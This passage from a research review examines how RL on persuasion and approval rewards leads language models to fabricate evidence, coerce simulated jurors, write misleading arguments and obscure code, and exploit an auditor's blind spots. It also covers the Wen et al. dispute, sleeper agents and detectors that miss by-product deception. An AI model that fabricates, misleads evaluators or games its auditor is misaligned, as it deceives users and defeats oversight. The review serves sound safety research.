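| With penalty, 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations, then penalty, 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalized prosecutors still became more persuasive, but they gained much less than the unrestricted ones and took twice as many steps. The effect of demonstrations had worn off when they were used alone, but they helped when combined with the penalty. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good arguments that the policy sometimes makes, and imitating a stronger model led it to make more of them. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

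Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. Distortions of fact were harder to remove, so the reduction does less to address fabrication. A model can stop telling jurors what probability to report without becoming much less persuasive, whereas a convincing invented document may win the case.

Finally, Wei and colleagues tried teaching the prosecutor to recognize fabrications. Alongside the ordinary reward, they trained it to label statements as true or false. The statements were real evidence, paraphrases of it, versions with one detail altered, and the models' own inventions. The prosecutor learned to label them almost perfectly, but its use of misaligned strategies hardly changed. The penalty, by contrast, improved behavior without improving recognition much. The recognition training should have helped more if the main problem had been that the models couldn't tell fact from invention.

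### What the auditor misses

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, audited the strategies and supplied the penalty. The policy was therefore trained to avoid this auditor's objections, which the final test also counted. Part of the measured improvement could come from a shift to misconduct that the auditor doesn't detect.

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, or 91% for the six most common strategies. This suggests the auditor is generally competent, but the students were reviewing verdicts it had already given, which tends to increase agreement. The games came from untrained models and from models partway through penalty training, so the check didn't cover the end of training, when a policy has had the most time to learn the auditor's weaknesses. The remedies ranked similarly when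 DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, but that tests whether the persuasion works on a different juror, not whether the audits are correct.

The toy example shows how much a blind spot can matter. Suppose the auditor misses half of all fabrications at random. The average deduction drops from 0.3 to 0.15, and the best policy fabricates 33% of the time instead of 10%. Now suppose the auditor always misses one kind of fabrication, which makes up half of those the reference model writes. The policy can switch to that kind, and fabrication rises to 54%, but the rate measured by the audit would be about 3%. Checking a sample of the final policy's messages by hand, or with an auditor that wasn't used in training, would reveal the difference.

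Some misleading text breaks none of the 11 rules. After training with demonstrations and the penalty, Qwen3-4B argued the case of the sailor's bag again and invented no documents. The juror still reached 82% after two arguments. In those arguments, the prosecutor never mentioned one defendant's wife's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room. A prosecutor can legitimately leave this out in this game, but a customer would have reason to complain if a sales agent did the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that a model's technically true but misleading statements did more harm to people's decisions after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

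One way to catch omissions is to measure what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, do this with a score called belief misalignment. In the house-selling game that Wei and colleagues borrowed, the true features of the house are known. Suppose it has no garage and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90%, the buyer's error grows by 0.4, even if every sentence was literally true. If an honest answer lowers it to 10%, the error shrinks by 0.4. The score adds up these changes over all the features and divides by the number of messages the seller sent. Across four kinds of conversation, it correlated with human ratings of deception more strongly (0.79) than the other measures tested.

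Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score as a penalty in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model acting as a seller. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. They describe this as no significant sacrifice. The drop of about a quarter seems notable, although scores varied widely between conversations. Training the model only to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left task reward at 0.52, which some developers might prefer.

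The results for untrained sellers also matter for the choice of reference model. In the house game, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.20 before instruction training and 0.67 after. In the nutrition game, instruction training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.44 to 0.13. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, including any tendency to mislead, so it is worth measuring how often the reference model misleads people on the actual task before training starts.

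Measuring belief misalignment and auditing for fabricated evidence both require someone to know the truth. A developer can check claims about a product against a fixed list of facts. This is much harder for open political argument, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models were also less accurate.

### When people are the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, the model was given a story of around 5,000 tokens and a question about it, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to write a program that solves a given problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, but the training rewards only approximated what a human evaluator would approve.

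For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and a more general one was trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly write a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per answer, with the story available, and 10 programming students ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

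The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

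The models had hardly become more accurate. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators were not lazier. Most evaluators also made more errors with the trained models, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Better writing was part of the reason the reading model misled evaluators. It invented quotations both before and after training, but evaluators sometimes found the earlier ones nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones supported the chosen answer. In one argument about academic publishing, the model quoted precise economic statistics that it had made up, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model also tended to start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which alerted evaluators that something was wrong. A coherence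 reward would have encouraged the model to fix this inconsistency.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code wrote and ran a few tests instead, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and these models misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the approval-like reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

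### The dispute over the reading experiment

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut each story to a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

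The policy's behavior fits this account. In re-runs of the original setup, it answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer Llama model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the older model or its lack of reasoning must have contributed to the original decline.

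The replication by Fluri and colleagues covered only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. Their case on programming is weaker. They found that the software shortened roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could push a model towards dense code, but they didn't test what happens without those limits. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

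Wen and colleagues replied that common training software shortens long inputs and that developers with less computing power may have to accept this. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice. The critics have the stronger argument for ordinary RLHF. The human evaluators had three minutes with the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. No sensible developer would hide a text from a model that is supposed to answer questions about it.

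The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained: people approved more of their wrong answers. It is unclear how often a well-built training run would produce such a model. In persuasion, though, the person giving the reward normally can't check the facts. The Old Bailey juror can't see the evidence, and a hotel manager on the phone can't look up what nearby hotels charge. Shortening the stories made the reading task a poor test of ordinary question answering but, by accident, a fairly good model of persuading an uninformed audience.

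### Misleading on purpose and as a by-product

Some researchers deliberately reward or train a model to mislead. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover earned reward for convincing a verifier of wrong solutions, and half of Radhakrishnan's debaters had to defend the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also discuss "sleeper agents", models fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Such experiments show what a model can do when it is trained to mislead, and they provide models known to mislead for testing detectors. They don't measure how often models mislead when nobody intends them to.

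That requires a reward that someone might plausibly use in a product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of twenty people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winning message. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points.

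| Model and task | Gain | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages usually became more common but remained a small minority, and for Llama on social media they became rarer. El and Zou's headline 188.6% increase in disinformation refers to the last row, a rise of about three percentage points. They also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So at least some of what works on simulated customers also works on real ones.

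The Old Bailey prosecutor, by contrast, ended up fabricating in nearly every game. It had 100 rounds of reinforcement learning against a juror who believed anything presented as evidence, while El and Zou's models made a single pass through a set of winning messages. The amount of by-product deception evidently depends a great deal on how intensive the training is and how much reward a lie can bring. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver, when trained without a critic, also learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, though nobody had asked it to deceive the judge.

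Detectors that work on deliberate deception may fail on accidental deception. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activations and had detected sleeper agents almost perfectly. On the programming model they had trained, the method did little better than guessing, even after they tried to improve it. A sleeper agent behaves differently when its trigger phrase appears, and a detector can pick up that difference. A model that has learned to write convincing programs may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. Developers who want to use such a detector to monitor a model trained to persuade should therefore test it on a model trained with the same persuasion reward, using fact-checked claims.
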